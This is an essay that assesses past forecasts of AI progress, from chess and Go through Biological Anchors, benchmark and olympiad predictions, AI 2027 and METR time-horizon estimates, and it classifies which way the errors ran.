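Even in chess, people could disagree about when computers surpassed the best human players. After Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, Levy (1997) concluded that it was among the world's top four players, not that it was clearly the best. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that the highest machine rating on a Swedish list, which tests programs on standard hardware, did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. A forecast of 2006 would therefore have been correct if the milestone was the highest rating, but nine years late if it was winning the match.

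### Go surprised people who weren't following the programs' ratings

"Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search" (2016) reported that Google's program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, which experts had expected to take at least another ten years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014. Levy had predicted 2035. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

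Levy explained that he had been wrong because strong Go players often can't say why a move is good, so he didn't see how programmers could get that knowledge into a machine. AlphaGo learned it from records of games and then by playing against itself. Levy was right that the usual method wouldn't work, but he didn't foresee how soon a different method would succeed.

In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, correctly predicted a world-champion Go machine within ten years. But he wrongly expected it to win by the kind of brute-force search that had worked in chess, and he dismissed the random sampling of games that AlphaGo later used alongside its neural networks.

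In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in programs' playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years. He was off by one year, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016). Progress then slowed, so the same method would probably have given a later date in early 2015. In the months before AlphaGo's first victory, other programs improved quickly by adding neural networks. One from Facebook gained two or three amateur ranks.

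Yudkowsky described AlphaGo as at least a decade ahead of trend, but he was comparing it with experts' expectations rather than with a trend in playing strength. Brundage thought it was perhaps a few years ahead, and that much of the lead came from Google's unusual effort. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more than any earlier Go program, and the team had 15 to 20 people when rivals had one or two. On a small computer, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs.

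Brundage's case would be stronger if more people had published extrapolations before the match, because one good forecast could be luck. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* also warns that its data mix very different hardware and rating systems. Programs in one 2014 event, for example, ran on two-core laptops. Still, someone following the ratings could have suspected that 2035 was too late without knowing how AlphaGo would work.

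### Asking how far the field had come

Robin Hanson's forecast of a century or more relied on experts' impressions. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, reports that the few researchers he asked at a 2012 conference roughly agreed that their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. If f is the fraction covered, then at a constant rate

years still to go = 20 × (1 − f) / f

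This gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson kept asking people until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, which implies 80 more years. By the early 2020s, one kind of language model could translate, summarise and answer questions well enough for everyday use by millions of people.

The formula greatly overestimates the time remaining if progress speeds up. Suppose a field's rate of progress doubles every five years and it has covered 5% of the distance after 20 years. It would cover the other 95% in about 21 years, but the formula gives 380. Most of Hanson's first respondents hadn't noticed any acceleration, but several people he asked later had. Henry Kautz told him in 2016 that language research had covered 10% of the distance, with a noticeable acceleration in the previous five years.

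AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* shows how much Hanson's estimate depended on whom he asked. His respondents' answers imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for human-level AI. A larger 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers much the same question, and their answers imply 36 years. The implied wait was 142 years for those with at least 20 years in their field and 24 years for those with less than ten. Newer researchers had mostly seen the fast recent progress, and 67% of all respondents said progress in their field was accelerating.

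Experts' estimates of progress also didn't match their predicted dates. Grace (2015) noticed in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that experts in surveys put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away, while researchers in most subfields reported having covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in 20 years. Both estimates were based on impressions, so comparing them couldn't show which was better.

Hanson's method also assumed that each subfield would reach human level through its own slow work, but deep learning improved many of them at once. Erdil finds a related mistake in a 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. They assumed that a computer can do a job only if a programmer can write down the procedure for it, but learning systems don't need a written procedure.

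### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020 was a much more careful attempt. She wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.
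2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how quickly computing will get cheaper, and how much developers will spend on one training run.
4. Find the year in which somebody can afford the run.

The first step was the hardest because Cotra had no way to measure the requirement. She took several possible answers from biology and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What it uses to estimate the training requirement | Weight |
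|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network about as powerful as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
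| Evolution | Computation in all animals' brains over evolutionary history | 10% |

Ajeya Cotra's forecast combined several estimates of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Some of these depended on the horizon, which is how long a system has to act before it finds out how well it did. A system with a horizon of a week needs much more computation for each lesson. Epoch AI explains that Cotra left the last 10% of the probability for the possibility that all of the estimates were far too low. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports.

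Yudkowsky criticized the threshold in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). He argued that the amount of computation in a brain doesn't show how much a machine built on different principles would need. He considered the amount used by evolution even less relevant, since developers don't train AI the way evolution produced brains. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. He expected AI sooner than Cotra's median.

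Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, praised the method on his blog Cold Takes as the best available way to estimate the date. He later argued that it bounds the date rather than pinpointing it. On that reading, an early arrival wouldn't refute the method. But people had mostly quoted its median, and a bound in the 2050s gives little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030.

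### What Biological Anchors got wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He used a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared Epoch AI's measurements with the growth rates from Cotra and from Tom Davidson's 2023 update. The last row of the table below assumes that the required training compute is a trillion times what GPT-3 used, which is roughly the gap Alexander describes.

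| | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute each year | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms each year | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Combined growth each year | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow a trillionfold | 22 years | 12 years |

Cotra's median was later than 22 years because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first few years. She and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computing, when few people expected companies to build data centres on anything like the present scale. Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress, and correcting that alone would cut the 22 years to 13.

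Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match the 2012 network AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She lowered this to about 30%, partly because researchers can work directly on a fixed benchmark but not on an AI that nobody has built. Later work showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. Lowering the estimate therefore made it less accurate, but even 68% would have been far too low.

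Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. In an early critique, nostalgebraist pointed out that this part relied on little more than one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI researcher, objected that she had entered the most important growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median. Kokotajlo later recalled putting his own numbers into her spreadsheet and getting a median of around 2030.

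Alexander thinks the anchors held up well. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. One critic replied that this is more worrying than reassuring, because the evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, and a method that produces such an irrelevant number might not produce better ones elsewhere. Averaging reduces random errors in sensible estimates, but it doesn't make irrelevant estimates useful.

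The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that nothing like Yudkowsky's new paradigm had appeared. By one estimate, training GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much compute as training GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before answering, which Cotra hadn't included. Another participant replied that this gave perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost, but that long answers soon become too expensive to keep extending. If so, reasoning models made the forecast less accurate but weren't the main reason it was late.

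Nobody can yet check Cotra's threshold, because transformative AI hasn't arrived, but people have measured the growth rates and found that she was wrong about them. Alexander says the forecast was about twenty years too late, compared with what people expect now. Crox got 2030 by putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model. One defender still thinks a date around 2045 is reasonable for Cotra's milestone, which requires an economic boom and not just very capable AI.

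### Scores and medals

Some forecasts looked only a few years ahead, which makes them easier to grade. MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. In 2021, the best model solved 6.9% of the test problems. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict later scores, and they expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, so progress that they had expected to take about four years took less than one.

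In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH benchmark. Superforecasters put the chance of a score as high as the best one as of June 2025 at 9.3%, and AI experts put it at 21.4%. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky had published their own odds for this in 2021.

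| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | at least 16% |

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally on this question should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano. But Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, and one event isn't enough to tell whether any of these people give reliable odds. Gold would have been much easier to forecast after July 2024, when a DeepMind system finished one point short of it.

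AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It describes year by year how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027, and it includes many numbers that readers can check. In early 2026 the group graded its 2025 predictions and found that progress on the measured quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event two years into the scenario would take about three years. One missed prediction was that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best models scored about 75% that August.

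The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting each prediction separately gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 were about compute, which suggests that the compute predictions came closer to the scenario than the rest. Most of the written predictions were also on schedule, but the scenario had the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead was two months or less. The group calculated that at 65% of the original pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. It moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in compute and research staff to slow.

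### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

In January 2026, Cotra went back to forecasting from a single trend. The best measured time horizon was then about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Since progress seemed to have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. She withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

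Her new guess was over 100 hours. Going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months requires doubling every 3.3 months. The doubling time METR reported in November, 3.6 months, would give about 80 hours, also well above her first range. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Her January forecast was very probably too low, though the benchmark can't show by how much.

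Cotra also questioned whether very long tasks need very long horizons. One person has to hold all the details of an hour's debugging in mind, but a team can divide a month-long software project among its members. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, some of them might manage others on a project of almost any length. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a large project well can take months. If it works even partly, forecasters who require a horizon as long as the project are setting the threshold too high.

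### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, much earlier than most surveyed researchers would have expected. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach dozens of milestones in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics exam for American undergraduates, was around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best student got 90.

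In a 2023 follow-up survey, experts estimated when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median estimate was about 27 years away, or around 2050, even though the experts had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. The size of the error depends partly on how much credit the mathematicians deserve, because the question was about AI solving the problem.

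A few individuals did better. In 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI in 2026, when people used it properly, would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research". In early 2024 Christian Szegedy, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, moved his predicted date for a superhuman AI mathematician from 2029 to 2026. Both were about right on when AI would do serious mathematics, but neither said which theorem it would prove.

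Predicting which theorem will be proved is much harder. Around 1920 the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that none of them would live to see a proof of a certain property of the number 2^√2. Mathematicians proved the result about 2^√2 within about ten years, while the Riemann hypothesis took more than a century. METR's scale also measures tasks by how long they take people, so nobody could have placed an unsolved problem like the Riemann hypothesis on it.

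Forecasting that AI will solve at least one famous problem is easier than forecasting which one. Suppose there are 20 such problems, and AI has an independent 10% chance of solving each in a given year. The chance that it solves at least one is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Someone who names a particular problem has only a 10% chance of being right. The numbers are invented, and real chances wouldn't be independent, because a model that can solve one famous problem is more likely to solve another. But the example shows why a forecaster might reasonably expect a model to prove a major theorem soon and still be surprised if it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

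### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters can be wrong about how fast a metric improves, how high it must go to reach the milestone, or whether an essential idea is missing. Most of the numerical forecasts were wrong mainly about the rate of improvement. Errors about missing ideas are harder to distinguish from errors about the rate, because a new idea often appears in the data as faster improvement.

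| Forecast | Main source of error | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess | Rate, guessed without a metric | Too early |
| Levy's 1986 chess trend | Rate, slightly | Too early |
| Levy on Go | A new idea arrived sooner than he expected | Too late |
| Hanson's respondents | Rate, assumed constant | Probably too late |
| Biological Anchors | Rate of algorithmic progress | Probably too late |
| MATH scores for 2022 | Rate | Too low |
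| AI 2027's numbers for 2025 | Rate | Too early |
| Cotra's time horizon for 2026 | Rate | Probably too low |

Threshold errors are rare in this list partly because people can't discover them until the milestone arrives. Anyone could look up the threshold for chess, and benchmark forecasts don't need one. Moravec's forecast for 2010 is the clearest example of a threshold error, because computers reached the speed he had specified and human-level AI didn't follow.

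Early forecasting errors mostly made AI seem closer than it was, but since 2012 most have made it seem further away. Moving every date earlier to compensate would be a mistake, because some recent forecasts were already too early. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, but the company's driverless taxis didn't open to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later. Both forecasts concerned work in the physical world or in hospitals, where AI needs more than a high test score to replace people.
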